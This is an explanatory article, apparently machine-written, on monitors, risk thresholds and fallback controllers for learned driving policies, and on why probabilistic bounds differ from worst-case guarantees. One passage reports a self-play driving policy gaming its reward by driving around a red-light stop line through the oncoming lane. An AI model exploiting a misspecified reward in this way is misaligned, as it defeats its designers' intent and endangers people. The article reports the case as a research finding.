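# Probability thresholds and fallback policies for learned driving, and why a low crash probability is not a safety guarantee

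## What a monitored driving policy is, and what guaranteeing its safety would mean

A learned driving policy is a function that maps what a vehicle observes to a driving action, such as a steering angle or a braking force. Engineers train it on data rather than writing its rules by hand, and nobody can list in advance what it will do in every situation. Many designs therefore add a monitor and a fallback policy. The monitor scores each proposed action, or the whole situation, for danger while the vehicle drives. The fallback policy, which may be a cautious controller, a set of rules or a human driver, takes over when the score passes a threshold. The term "safety guarantee" is often used in papers on such systems, and it can mean quite different things.

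Suppose a car is following a slow lorry on a motorway, and its learned policy proposes moving into the left lane, where another car is coming up from behind. The monitor scores the danger of that manoeuvre at 0.04, which is above the threshold of 0.01, so the car stays in its lane and brakes. With a score of 0.004, it would have changed lanes. *Attention and Risk-Aware Decision Framework for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a check of this kind, in which the software samples points along the planned lane change, adds up the risk at each, and discards the manoeuvre before execution if the total fails a fixed safety limit. In one of the paper's examples, the total is very near the limit and the lane change is still accepted, because the check treats a manoeuvre that barely passes the same as one that passes easily.

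### The control loop

Each round of the loop starts with an observation, which can be camera images, laser scans, or a processed list of nearby vehicles and lanes. The learned policy uses it to compute a proposed action, either a single steering and pedal command or a planned path for the next few seconds. The monitor assigns the proposal a risk score, and the system compares the score with the threshold. If the score is low enough, the car executes the proposal; if not, it executes the fallback policy's action. The car moves and the traffic around it reacts, so the next observation depends partly on what the car just did. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) expresses the decision as one rule, which applies the nominal command if it belongs to the set of admissible commands and otherwise applies the safe command, which is to keep to the lane and slow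 down.

The meaning of a threshold depends on what the score measures. In *ProbGuard* (2025), the score is an estimated probability of staying safe. With a threshold of 0.7, the monitor intervenes when that estimate drops below 70%, so the car may continue with an estimated chance of up to 30% of violating the safety requirement. The driving agent in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) instead runs several neural networks and rejects an action when their estimates of its value vary too much. Its score measures that variation, so a score of 0.02 does not mean a 2% chance of a crash.

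Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, tested a learned policy with a monitor and a fallback on a real car in San Francisco. The policy, trained on 300 hours of expert driving, proposes a path. Hand-written checks then test whether the car can physically follow the path, whether the path breaks traffic rules, and whether it would lead to a collision with other road users, given their predicted positions. The checks label the path feasible or infeasible rather than giving it a graded score. When a path fails, the system generates alternatives that hold speed, hold distance or stop, and takes the feasible one closest to the original proposal. Over more than 150 miles of public road, with human safety drivers on board, the fallback was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time.

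### States, unsafe states and the Markov decision process

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including the position and speed of every vehicle and pedestrian, the layout of the road, and what the traffic lights show. An observation is the part of the state that reaches the policy. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016), which introduced the SafeDAgger monitor, illustrates this distinction with a front-facing camera. A cyclist hidden behind a parked van is part of the state but does not appear in the camera frame. A monitor that uses the same frame has no more information about the cyclist than the policy has.

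An action is anything the controller can command, and a policy is the rule that picks an action based on the observations so far. Some policies pick at random according to set probabilities.

A state is unsafe if a crash has happened or if no available action can still prevent one. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) points out that some states satisfy every constraint at the moment but make a later violation unavoidable. For example, suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, 40 metres from a stationary obstacle. If it can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 56 metres to stop, so it will crash unless it has room to swerve. A monitor has to raise the alarm before the car enters an unsafe state, while braking can still prevent a crash.

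Most traffic situations are less clear-cut, because nobody knows what the other drivers will do. The usual mathematical model for this is the Markov decision process. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, define it as a set of states, a starting state, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of the possible next states for each state and action. In the lorry example, the action "change lanes" might lead with probability 0.98 to a state where the car behind makes room, with 0.0199 to one where it brakes hard, and with 0.0001 to a collision. Once the policy is also fixed, the probability of ever reaching a crash state from the start is a definite number. Heck and colleagues require this probability not to exceed a bound ν, which they call the safety threshold. This bound covers the entire run, whereas the monitor's threshold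 in the lorry example applies to one score at one moment. Keeping every score below the monitor's threshold does not by itself keep the crash probability for the whole run within ν.

The Markov assumption is that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, accept this for the car's own motion but doubt it for other road users. A driver who has been tailgating for the last kilometre is more likely to do something rash than one who arrived a second ago at the same distance and speed. Modellers can add such history to the state, or treat the other driver's mood as a hidden part of it, but a proof about a Markov decision process applies to real driving only to the extent that the chosen state includes whatever affects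 what happens next.

### Why training alone gives no assurance

Developers train driving policies mainly in two ways. In imitation learning, the policy learns from recordings to reproduce the actions of an expert, usually a human driver. In reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error, mostly in simulation, to maximize a numerical reward.

An expert rarely drifts towards the kerb, so recordings of expert driving contain few examples of getting back from there. A policy that imitates the expert slightly imperfectly does drift, and it reaches situations that the expert never showed it. Zhang and Cho say that its behaviour then becomes unpredictable. A difference between the situations met in use and those in the training data is called distribution shift, and here the policy's own errors cause it.

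*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) considers a policy that acts 20 times a second, and so makes 1,200 decisions in a one-minute drive. Suppose a policy makes T decisions and errs at a small rate ε per decision in situations from the expert's driving. The chance that it errs at all during the drive is at most about Tε, and after the first error every remaining step may go badly, for up to T bad steps. Multiplying the two shows that the number of bad steps beyond the expert's grows at most in proportion to T²ε, a bound Kieto takes from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Many policies do far better than this upper limit, but it means that a low error on recorded data cannot establish how well the car drives.

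Theoretical results can be worse for continuous actions such as steering angles. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed control problems in which any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in use that exceed its training error by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This happens even though the system damps small disturbances by itself. They also found that plain imitation works if the expert's data cover a wide enough spread of situations, and that policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this exponential growth.

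The gap also shows up in measurements. In *OPTED*, Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026) gave TransFuser, a public camera-based driving model, further imitation training on recorded drives. The average distance between its three-second plans and the human paths fell from 4.34 metres to 0.60. But when it drove in simulation, where its actions determined what it saw next, its scene score fell from 26.5% to 12.8%. This score rewards progress along the route and is zero if the car has an at-fault collision, leaves the road or strays from a corridor around the recorded path. A second model improved on both measures under the same treatment, so closer imitation does not always make driving worse, but it is a poor guide to how well a model drives. Training TransFuser on situations it reached by itself, with a stronger policy's answers as the targets, brought the score up to 41.8%.

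*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a case in which a policy trained by imitation follows a car that is slowing down, keeps planning to go straight ahead, and hits it from behind. The paper attributes the crash to how rarely the training data includes the dangerous moments before a stop.

Reinforcement learning removes part of this problem, since the policy is trained in situations that its own mistakes create. But it optimises average reward. In an overtaking example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, an ordinary overtake earns a reward between −1 and 1, and a crash, which happens with a tiny probability p, earns −r. If r is 1,000, a policy that crashes twice in a million overtakes instead of once loses only 0.001 of expected reward, and slightly brisker driving can make up for that. To give crashes enough weight, r must be much larger than 1/p, which here means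 well over a million. Such a large and rare penalty makes the training signal extremely noisy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore propose learning only the driving intentions and enforcing safety with hard constraints outside the learned part.

The reward can also fail to match what its designers intended. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies by letting many copies drive among one another in simulation, one of them for the equivalent of 57 years. They penalised crossing a stop line on red, but the line spanned only the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they reviewed, the car drove around the line through the oncoming lane. Most of the other violations occurred because the traffic-light rules in training differed from those in the test.

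Schoellig and colleagues tabulate the guarantees that each family of methods provides, and they list "none intrinsic" for reinforcement learning without a model of the vehicle's dynamics. They list guarantees for imitation learning only with additions such as safety margins or a step that corrects the output, so in both cases any assurance has to come from something other than the training.

### Three claims that go by the name of safety

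A statement such as "In 10,000 test miles the car crashed once" is valuable because it records how an actual system behaved, but it covers only the conditions of the test. Kieto's policy drove for hours without a collision, alone on the road in a simulator. Sisask and colleagues cite a result for Gigaflow, an earlier driving policy trained by self-play, of more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. Neither result proves that the next kilometre will be safe.

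A probabilistic guarantee is a statement such as "If traffic behaves as the model describes, the chance of a crash on this trip is at most one in a million." *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form, in which the system stays within a set of safe states over the whole time horizon with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated chance of failure. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) instead applies its probabilistic constraint to each time step separately. This can be a far weaker guarantee, because the chance of failure can accumulate over 1,200 steps in a minute.

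A worst-case guarantee covers every behaviour within stated limits, including the most hostile one. An example is "If the car ahead never brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared, and this car's sensors and brakes work as specified, this car cannot run into it." This guarantee does not include an estimate of how likely hard braking is.

Brunke and colleagues sort methods in a similar way, into those that guarantee a safety constraint, those that satisfy it with a given probability, and those that only encourage it, for instance through a penalty during training. A system trained with such encouragement may or may not perform safely in tests. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), most research on safe reinforcement learning only encourages safety, so a method called "safe" in a paper's title often doesn't guarantee safety, either absolutely or with a given probability.

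Vitelli and colleagues describe SafetyNet as "guaranteeing certain interpretable safety constraints, such as avoidance of collisions". In their simulations, the fallback cut collisions from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles, counting any approach within five centimetres as a collision. That is a large improvement, but a system that still collides about once every 220 miles does not guarantee collision avoidance in the ordinary sense. SafetyNet checks the planned path against *predicted* positions, and the researchers attribute some of the remaining failures to uncertainty in those predictions.

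Both kinds of guarantee are conditional. Brunke and colleagues say that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the formal problem. Some of these assumptions are easy to overlook. For example, the theory in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that a feasible fallback action exists. Braking behind the lorry is a feasible fallback only if the following driver has left enough room.

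Under the same assumptions, a worst-case guarantee implies a crash probability of zero, and therefore any probabilistic bound. A probabilistic bound does not imply a worst-case guarantee, because even with a bound of one in a million, the crash could happen on the next trip. Heck and colleagues explain that to rule this out, a classical shield, which uses a model of the environment to block actions, must block every action that could lead to a bad state with any positive probability, and this may leave few actions to choose from. In the Markov model of the lorry example, the 0.0001 chance of collision would be enough to forbid the lane change permanently.

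Even if a crash is unlikely on any one trip, it becomes likely over enough trips. If the true chance of a crash is p on each trip and trips are independent, the chance of at least one crash in n trips is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a million, this reaches about 50% after 700,000 trips and 95% after 3 million. A city with a million such trips a day should expect roughly one crash a day, or one every hundred days if each trip were a hundred times safer. A worst-case guarantee does not weaken with more trips as long as its assumptions hold, but more trips make it more likely that an assumption will fail, for example because a car ahead brakes harder than assumed, at 9 metres per second squared.

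## Monitors that detect disagreement or unfamiliar situations

Crashes are rare, so few recorded examples show what leads to one. Many researchers have therefore built monitors that score something easier to measure. Some score disagreement, either between the learned policy's action and an expert's or among several networks or sampled plans. Others score how much the current situation differs from the training data. None of these scores is a crash probability, and a threshold on one can prevent a crash only if the score rises before the crash.

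### Predicting disagreement with an expert

DAgger, a training method by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, addresses drift in policies trained by imitation. The partly trained policy drives, an expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action, and the policy trains again on the enlarged dataset. Labeling every situation soon exhausts a human expert, and a partly trained policy can crash while it drives. Zhang and Cho designed SafeDAgger to reduce both problems by training a monitor to predict when the policy's action would differ from the expert's.

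For a situation s, they define the deviation as the squared difference between two steering angles:

ε(s) = (u(s) − u*(s))²

Here u is the learned policy's steering angle and u* is the expert's, both on a scale from −1 to 1. The policy also outputs a brake command, which the deviation ε does not include. A situation gets the label 1 (safe) if ε is at most the threshold τ, and 0 (unsafe) otherwise. Zhang and Cho set τ to 0.0025, which corresponds to a steering difference of 0.05, or 2.5% of the full range. They chose this value without using crash data, so that roughly a fifth of the initial training examples would count as unsafe.

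Computing the label takes the expert's action, and the point of the monitor is to do without that. So they trained a small network to predict the label from signals inside the learned policy's own image-processing layers. The network outputs p, its estimated probability that the label is "safe", and training minimises the cross-entropy loss over N examples with labels yₙ:

L = −(1/N) Σ [yₙ log pₙ + (1 − yₙ) log(1 − pₙ)]

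The output p is the probability of staying close to the expert's steering, not the probability of avoiding a crash. A situation labelled safe adds about 0.1 to the sum if p is 0.9 and 2.3 if p is 0.1, so confident mistakes add the most.

The full algorithm runs in rounds:

1. The expert drives, and the recordings train a first version of the learned policy and of the monitor.
2. The learned policy drives, and the expert takes over whenever the monitor's output is "unsafe".
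3. The algorithm keeps only the situations that the monitor flagged, and adds them to the training data with the expert's actions as the targets.
4. The policy and the monitor train again on the enlarged data, and the next round starts at step 2.

Zhang and Cho tested this in TORCS, a car-racing simulator whose tracks they repainted to look like multi-lane highways. The expert was a rule-based controller that read the positions and speeds of other cars directly from the simulator. The policy and the monitor received only camera images. They trained on seven tracks and tested on three others, for up to three laps each, with and without traffic.

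After only the first step, the learned policy drove poorly on its own. With the monitor and the expert it drove perfectly, and the expert was in control 7.11% of the time without traffic and 10.81% of the time with traffic. After three rounds, the learned policy drove perfectly on its own, and the expert's share of the driving had fallen. Plain DAgger improved more slowly with the same number of added examples. These results come from at most nine laps in each condition, far too few to establish a low crash rate.

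The deviation measure leaves out braking, so it can miss a dangerous mistake. Suppose the car is heading for a stationary vehicle with no free lane beside it. The expert would steer straight and brake hard, but the learned policy steers straight and does not brake. The deviation is zero, so the situation is labeled "safe". Zhang and Cho say that other error measures can be used instead, and one that included braking would fix this problem.

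The basic monitor also predicts deviation only at the present moment, when it may be too late to act. One extra run, with the monitor trained to predict deviation a second ahead, showed a similar trend.

### Agreement by chance

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) argues against using one fixed limit on how far a car's actions may deviate from the expert's. Such a limit is too strict far from danger, as on a wide, empty road, where a car can steer quite differently from the expert without harm, and too loose near hazards like a wall, where a small difference can cause a crash.

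They also found that a policy can match the expert's action by luck in a situation it has no data on, so a match there gives no reason to trust its next action.

Their remedy was a second condition. They trained an ensemble, which is a group of networks that all learn the same task. The networks give similar answers near the training data and tend to diverge elsewhere. The learned policy may act only if

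‖ā − a*‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ,

where ā is the average action of the ensemble, a* is the expert's action, and σ² is the variance of the ensemble's actions. Menda and colleagues call the first condition the discrepancy rule and the second the doubt rule. The doubt rule rests on an assumption about experts, namely that they keep away from danger. If so, dangerous situations are scarce in the data, and the networks will disagree about them. Ideally the permitted deviation would shrink as doubt grows, but the researchers settled for two fixed limits because these are easier to interpret.

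Menda and colleagues compared the rules on an inverted pendulum, a balancing task whose state is just an angle and a speed, so they could plot every state in which each rule let the learned policy act. They set the two thresholds so that both rules permitted the same share of states. The discrepancy rule's permitted states were scattered across the plot, including dangerous regions where the policy agreed with the expert by chance. The doubt rule's permitted states clustered around the training data. In a second experiment, with a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, the doubt rule produced better learned policies for the same loss in the joint performance of policy and expert. Combining the rules was more cautious than using either alone. They did not test driving, and they had no strict definition of a failure for the running robot.

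The discrepancy rule needs the expert's action at every step, so a car driving without an expert can apply only the doubt rule. That rule doesn't limit how far the car may deviate from what the expert would do in familiar situations. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that their method conflates safety with familiarity, and they give "bottleneck" states as the exception, where the expert must often pass close to danger to reach its goal. Driving has many such states. Passing an oncoming lorry on a narrow road is routine, so the training data may contain thousands of examples and the networks may agree closely, yet half a metre of error could cause a head-on crash.

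### Disagreement about the value of an action

Two studies from 2020 applied ensembles to driving policies trained by reinforcement learning. *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* covered highway driving, and *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, 2020) covered intersections. In both, ten networks estimate the Q-value of each available action, which is the total future reward expected if the car takes that action now and drives as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less.

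If all ten networks learned from the same experience in the same way, they might agree even where they had little to go on. The method keeps them apart in two ways. Each network has its own memory, and each new experience enters a given memory with probability 0.5. Each estimate is also the sum of a trainable part and a random part that never changes:

Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + β pₖ(s, a)

Here f is the trainable network, p is a second network frozen at its random starting values, and β sets the weight of p. In situations that are common in training, f learns to compensate for p, and the ten sums converge. The sums still differ in rare situations, where f has had little training.

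The risk score is the coefficient of variation, cᵥ, which is the standard deviation of the ten estimates divided by their mean. If the estimates average 0.80, a standard deviation of 0.032 gives a cᵥ of 0.04, and a standard deviation of 0.20 gives a cᵥ of 0.25. Dividing by the mean makes the score depend on how good the action looks as well as how much the networks disagree, so the same spread gives a much higher score when the average is close to zero.

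The car then picks the action with the highest average Q-value among those whose cᵥ is below the threshold, and it uses the fallback only if no action qualifies. This is more flexible than SafeDAgger's rule, which hands over control whenever the monitor's output is "unsafe", because the policy can keep driving with another action when its first choice is rejected.

In the highway study, the policy drove a 16-metre lorry and trailer on a simulated one-way road with three lanes, among cars travelling at 15 to 35 metres per second. Once training had settled, cᵥ for the chosen actions was about 0.01, with little spread, and this led the researchers to a threshold of 0.02. The fallback was to stay in lane and brake at 4 metres per second squared. They then put the lorry in situations that had never occurred in training:

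- A vehicle had stopped in the lorry's lane, and slower traffic blocked the next one. The policy's preferred action was to keep its speed, which would have caused a crash. When the stopped vehicle came within the sensor range of 200 metres, cᵥ rose above the threshold for every action and the lorry braked. From 25 metres per second it needed about 78 metres to stop.
- A car approached from behind in the neighbouring lane at 55 metres per second, while a slow vehicle ahead gave the lorry a reason to overtake. Changing lanes had the highest average value but a cᵥ just above 0.025. Braking gently had about 0.015, so the lorry did that and changed lanes after the car had passed.
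- With oncoming vehicles, cᵥ was consistently above 0.2, ten times the threshold.

In the first two cases, a comparison policy with a single network and no such score crashed. But the margin in the second case was small, and a threshold of 0.03 might have allowed the lane change.

At the intersections, one to four other cars approached with desired speeds of 8 to 12 metres per second. Four times a second, the policy chose whether to take the right of way, give way, or follow one of the other cars. After about a million training steps, the mean cᵥ of the chosen actions settled near 0.04, and 99% of them scored below 0.15. Hoel and colleagues set the threshold at 0.2 so that the fallback would rarely interrupt driving in familiar traffic. Choosing the threshold this way limits false alarms but does not establish what share of the dangerous actions will score above 0.2. They leave a more systematic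 method to future work. The fallback was to give way, with harder braking than the policy could normally use.

Without the threshold, the trained policy had occasional collisions in the 100 test episodes, which came from the same distribution as the training episodes. In one collision, the policy braked too late, and cᵥ rose sharply during the mistake. Applying the threshold removed all the collisions. But the researchers had used the same 100 episodes to determine the usual range of cᵥ, so this was not a test on fresh data.

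They then set all the other cars to a single speed and varied it from 10 metres per second, which is within the training range, to 20, which is well above it. The fallback took over more often as the speed rose, and it prevented most but not all of the collisions. In one collision it prevented, another car was approaching at 20 metres per second, and the policy's Q-values implied that its own car would get across first. The disagreement exceeded the threshold for every action while there was still room to stop.

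According to both studies, such a score is probably not enough by itself. The highway study says a formal safety guarantee would probably require a separate safety layer underneath, and the intersection study makes a similar point.

### Monitors for end-to-end planners

Many recent systems use an end-to-end planner, a trained model that turns camera or laser data into a planned path. Training ten copies of such a model takes a lot of computation, so recent monitors usually check for disagreement within a single model or between its successive outputs.

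Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025), in *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built a planner called EnDfuser on a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it into a plausible path. Different noise gives a different path, so one model can produce 128 candidate plans at once. With 128 plans, EnDfuser ran at 29 frames per second, compared with 33 for TransFuser++, the planner that supplied its perception component. The system calculates the variance of the speeds that the 128 plans call for, and if the variance exceeds a threshold, the car brakes to a stop. The best threshold was 0.4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.63 metres per second.

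On LAV, a simulated benchmark in towns that the planner had not trained on, this rule cut collisions with vehicles from 0.37 to 0.32 per kilometre. On Longest6, which has denser traffic, it cut them from 1.10 to 1.02, but the car ran out of time more often and its overall driving score fell slightly. With a threshold of 0.3, the Longest6 collision rate was 1.11, no better than without the rule.

Slower driving could explain the gain on LAV, so Wintel and colleagues also tried reducing the car's speed by a fixed amount. This could raise the driving score about as much, but with more timeouts, so they concluded that the rule tends to brake at the right moments. The LAV driving score rose from 76.4 to 78.1, a small gain compared with the standard deviation of 4 to 5 points between runs.

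A plan that keeps changing is another warning sign. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, adapted a monitor that scores how much recent plans and control commands have changed. They used it as a baseline for their own probe of a policy's internal representations. They ran the monitor with three end-to-end policies on Bench2Drive, a simulated benchmark, and checked whether the score was higher in the two seconds before a failure. Failures included collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and leaving the route. A random moment from those two seconds scored higher than a random other moment 71.5% to 81.0% of the time, depending on the policy, compared with 50% by chance.

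Liang and colleagues also set the threshold so that false alarms covered at most 5% of the other moments, or three seconds in every minute. Even with this many false alarms, the monitor gave some warning before only 50.5% to 72.3% of the failures. They chose these thresholds using the same routes they tested on. When they set the threshold beforehand on other routes, the monitor caught 60.1% of the failures of one policy, DriveTransformer.

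Vision-language-action models allow a different comparison because they produce written reasoning as well as a path. The monitor in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) checks whether the path matches the manoeuvre the text describes. It could detect a path that accelerates when the text describes yielding. If the model has misread the scene, though, the text and the path may match and both be wrong.

Other monitors detect unfamiliar input. One method is to train a network to compress and reconstruct its input, and to treat a poor reconstruction as a sign that the input is unlike the training data. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) builds on a statistical test called CUSUM, which adds up evidence over successive steps and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Accumulating evidence reduces false alarms but delays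 detection. The average delay was 8.2 steps when the detector was set up with advance knowledge of what the changed data would look like, and 12.4 steps without it. If the steps were a tenth of a second apart, a car at 30 metres per second would travel about 37 metres during the longer delay.

Some planners use uncertainty when choosing a path, without switching to a fallback. *SUPER-AD* (2025) describes a planner that gives each point on a map of the road a safety score. The score equals the estimated probability that the point is drivable when perception is certain, and moves towards 0.5 as uncertainty grows. Each candidate path receives the lowest score along it, so one uncertain patch can rule out an otherwise good path.

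*DriveMind* (2026) describes a model that keeps several interpretations of the scene, with weights wₖ that add up to 1, and measures its uncertainty by the entropy of the weights, U = −Σ wₖ log wₖ. Two equally likely interpretations give an entropy of 0.69, while weights of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. The planner takes the weighted interpretations as input, so it can allow for an unlikely one. This avoids abrupt handovers. But because the monitor raises no alarm, testers have a harder time counting missed failures and false alarms, and have to judge it by how the whole car drives.

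### Confident errors and harmless surprises

All of these methods treat disagreement or unfamiliarity as a sign of danger, and agreement or familiarity as a sign of safety. The experiments contain exceptions to both assumptions.

Wintel and colleagues describe a crash with no spike in uncertainty beforehand. EnDfuser changed lanes during a right turn without reacting to a vehicle on its right, and hit it. They suggest that the training data contained too few or too one-sided examples of such situations. All 128 plans come from one model trained on one set of data, so a gap in that data can affect every plan in the same way. The uncertainty score also measured only disagreement about speed, and this mistake was a lane change.

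*When World Models Lie* (2026) gives another example of a confident error. The car uses a world model, a network that predicts what the car will observe next. On a slippery stretch, the car travels further at each step than the world model predicts. One existing monitor checks whether its estimates of future safety agree with one another, but the monitor was trained on the world model's predictions, so its estimates can agree and still be wrong. The paper proposes comparing the world model's predictions with what the car then observes. The gap between them widens sharply as soon as the car enters the slippery stretch. This comparison can reveal the problem only after the car is sliding, but that may still leave time to slow down.

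A hidden hazard can also leave the score low. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) describes a planner that uses the uncertainty in its forecasts to decide when the car needs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, a cautious action such as a controlled stop. The planner detected 87.6% of the cases that needed one. Its rate of wrongly accepting a plan as valid was 2.70% overall and 5.14% at intersections with blocked views.

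False alarms are common too. Wintel and colleagues examined the 100 most uncertain moments from one full run of Longest6. Of these, 83 involved other road users, which suggests that the score responds to demanding traffic. But only 7 involved a collision, and another 9 involved unsafe behaviour such as cutting into traffic. In 17 cases the researchers could see no reason for the uncertainty.

Plans can disagree harmlessly when there are several good options. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a turn across traffic, where a driver might reasonably wait, creep forward or go. Sampled plans would then differ widely even if all of them were safe. Unfamiliar situations can also be harmless. A policy trained only on grey asphalt may produce a high unfamiliarity score on a red road surface that is just as easy to drive on.

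In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) measured how common both kinds of exception are. They trained a policy by self-play in which some simulated cars were rewarded for making their neighbours more uncertain. To measure uncertainty, they ran the network five times with randomly chosen parts switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. Their uncertainty score adds the spread in the estimated value of the situation to a measure of disagreement about which action to take. They sorted about 113,000 simulated drives into ten equal groups by this score, and counted a drive as a failure if the car collided, left the road or did not finish.

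The failure rate rose steadily from 1.01% in the least uncertain group to 14.96% in the most uncertain one, which is strong evidence that the score is related to danger. But each group had about 11,300 drives, so even the least uncertain one contained over 100 failures. A monitor that triggered the fallback only in the most uncertain group would do so needlessly in 85% of those drives, and would miss every failure in the other nine groups. Marvi and colleagues compared whole drives, so their figures do not show whether the score rises early enough for a fallback to help.

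Lowering the threshold catches more failures but causes more false alarms, and it doesn't change how the score ranks situations. A confident error gets a low score, so a threshold low enough to catch it would also stop the car for most harmless surprises. *CATPlan* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a small network on the internal features of an end-to-end planner to estimate the probability that the planned path will lead to a collision.

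## Monitors that estimate the probability of a crash

CATPlan is one of several monitors whose score is meant to be the probability of a crash. Some researchers calculate this probability from a model of traffic, and others train a network on past failures to predict it. A more recent idea is to consider many theories of how the world works and act on a pessimistic one. Each estimate depends on assumptions, and the monitor can miss crashes when they are wrong.

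### Calculating the probability from a model

In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) studied a left turn at a junction without traffic lights, with another car and a pedestrian nearby. They modelled the scene as a Markov decision process and ran a probabilistic model checker, a program that computes how likely a system is to meet a formal requirement. The requirement was to avoid any collision until the car had completed the turn and was 20 metres from the junction.

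For each state s and action a, the checker computes P(s, a), the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal safely after taking action a. It starts with P at 1 for goal states and 0 for all others, and repeats this update until the values stop changing:

P(s, a) ← Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) × max P(s′, a′)

The sum is over all possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in each. Collision states end the run, so their value stays at 0. Each repetition extends the calculation one more step into the future.

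The learned policy picks the action with the highest expected reward among those whose P is above a threshold λ. If no action qualifies, the car takes the safest one. Bouton and colleagues set λ to 0.9999, which allows a failure chance of up to one in 10,000.

Suppose the car is about to pull out, and in the model an approaching driver gives way with probability 0.99 and keeps coming with probability 0.01. If the driver gives way, the turn is certain to succeed. If the driver keeps coming, carrying on succeeds with probability 0.90 and braking hard with probability 0.995, so the maximum is 0.995. The value of pulling out is then

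0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.995 = 0.99995

The value of pulling out is above the threshold of 0.9999, so the car may pull out. If the other driver keeps coming, neither action reaches the threshold, and the car brakes hard because that is the safest option left. If the car were to carry on instead of braking, the value of pulling out would be only 0.999.

The score is therefore the chance of success if the car drives as safely as possible from the next step onwards. Bouton and colleagues write that the guarantee carries over to the trained policy. But that policy can take one barely acceptable action after another, and the small risks of these actions can add up over a drive.

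They compared the constrained policy with an unconstrained one that received a penalty for collisions, and reported these results from 10,000 simulations:

| Other road users | Collision rate, unconstrained | Collision rate, constrained | Time steps, unconstrained | Time steps, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian | 0.63% | 0% | 22.7 | 17.2 |
| One car | 0.20% | 0% | 14.8 | 22.4 |
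| A car and a pedestrian | 0.96% | 0% | 22.2 | 28.5 |

With the constraint, the car had no collisions in ten thousand runs, though that is too few runs to confirm a rate of one in 10,000. The constraint made the car slower when another car was present but faster when there was only a pedestrian. Raising the unconstrained policy's collision penalty did not work as a substitute, because at the highest penalty the car never left its starting position.

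The researchers also tried a policy that chose at random among the permitted actions. It had no collisions either, but it took 76 to 87 time steps to finish the turn. This is good evidence that the safety came from the threshold and not from anything the policy had learned.

All of these runs used the kind of traffic that the model described. The other car followed simple rules about giving way, with small random changes in acceleration, and the researchers assumed that its route was known. Bouton and colleagues say that the model must be conservative for the result to hold on real roads. In the example above, suppose that one real driver in ten keeps coming, instead of one in a hundred. The risk of pulling out is then ten times as high and the true value is 0.9995, but the checker would still output 0.99995 and the car would still pull out.

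The calculation also has to approximate a continuous world with a grid. The grid used steps of 2 metres for position and 2 metres per second for vehicle speed, with interpolation between the grid points. A stricter threshold can make up for the resulting error if the approximate size of that error is known.

Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) extended the method to busier junctions in a companion study, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments*. With one other car and one pedestrian, the grid already had about 23 million states, and each additional road user would multiply that number. They therefore scored every combination of one car, one pedestrian and one obstacle separately, and used the lowest value of P. They warn that this may be too cautious in a crowd, but it can also be too optimistic. If three independent dangers each leave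 a 0.99995 chance of success, the chance of getting past all three is about 0.99985, which is below the threshold even though each value is above it.

The companion study also added noisy sensors and obstacles that hid other road users. Five neural networks estimated where unseen cars and pedestrians might be, and the constrained policies again had no collisions in 10,000 simulations. The model checker still computed its probabilities as if every position and speed were known.

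### Learning the probability from past failures

A safety critic is a network that learns from experience to predict whether a given action in a given state will be followed by a failure. It does not need the transition probabilities for every possible camera image, which nobody can write down.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) describes two earlier systems of this kind. Richter and Roy trained a network to predict the chance that a planned action would fail, and used the prediction to trigger a hand-designed safety controller. Srinivasan and colleagues trained a critic to predict failures under the robot's current policy, and used the predictions both to shape the policy's training and to reject risky actions. Recovery RL keeps the critic but has two learned policies. The task policy pursues the goal, and a recovery policy, which aims only to lower the critic's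 score, takes over when the score for the proposed action exceeds a limit.

The critic's score Q should satisfy this equation:

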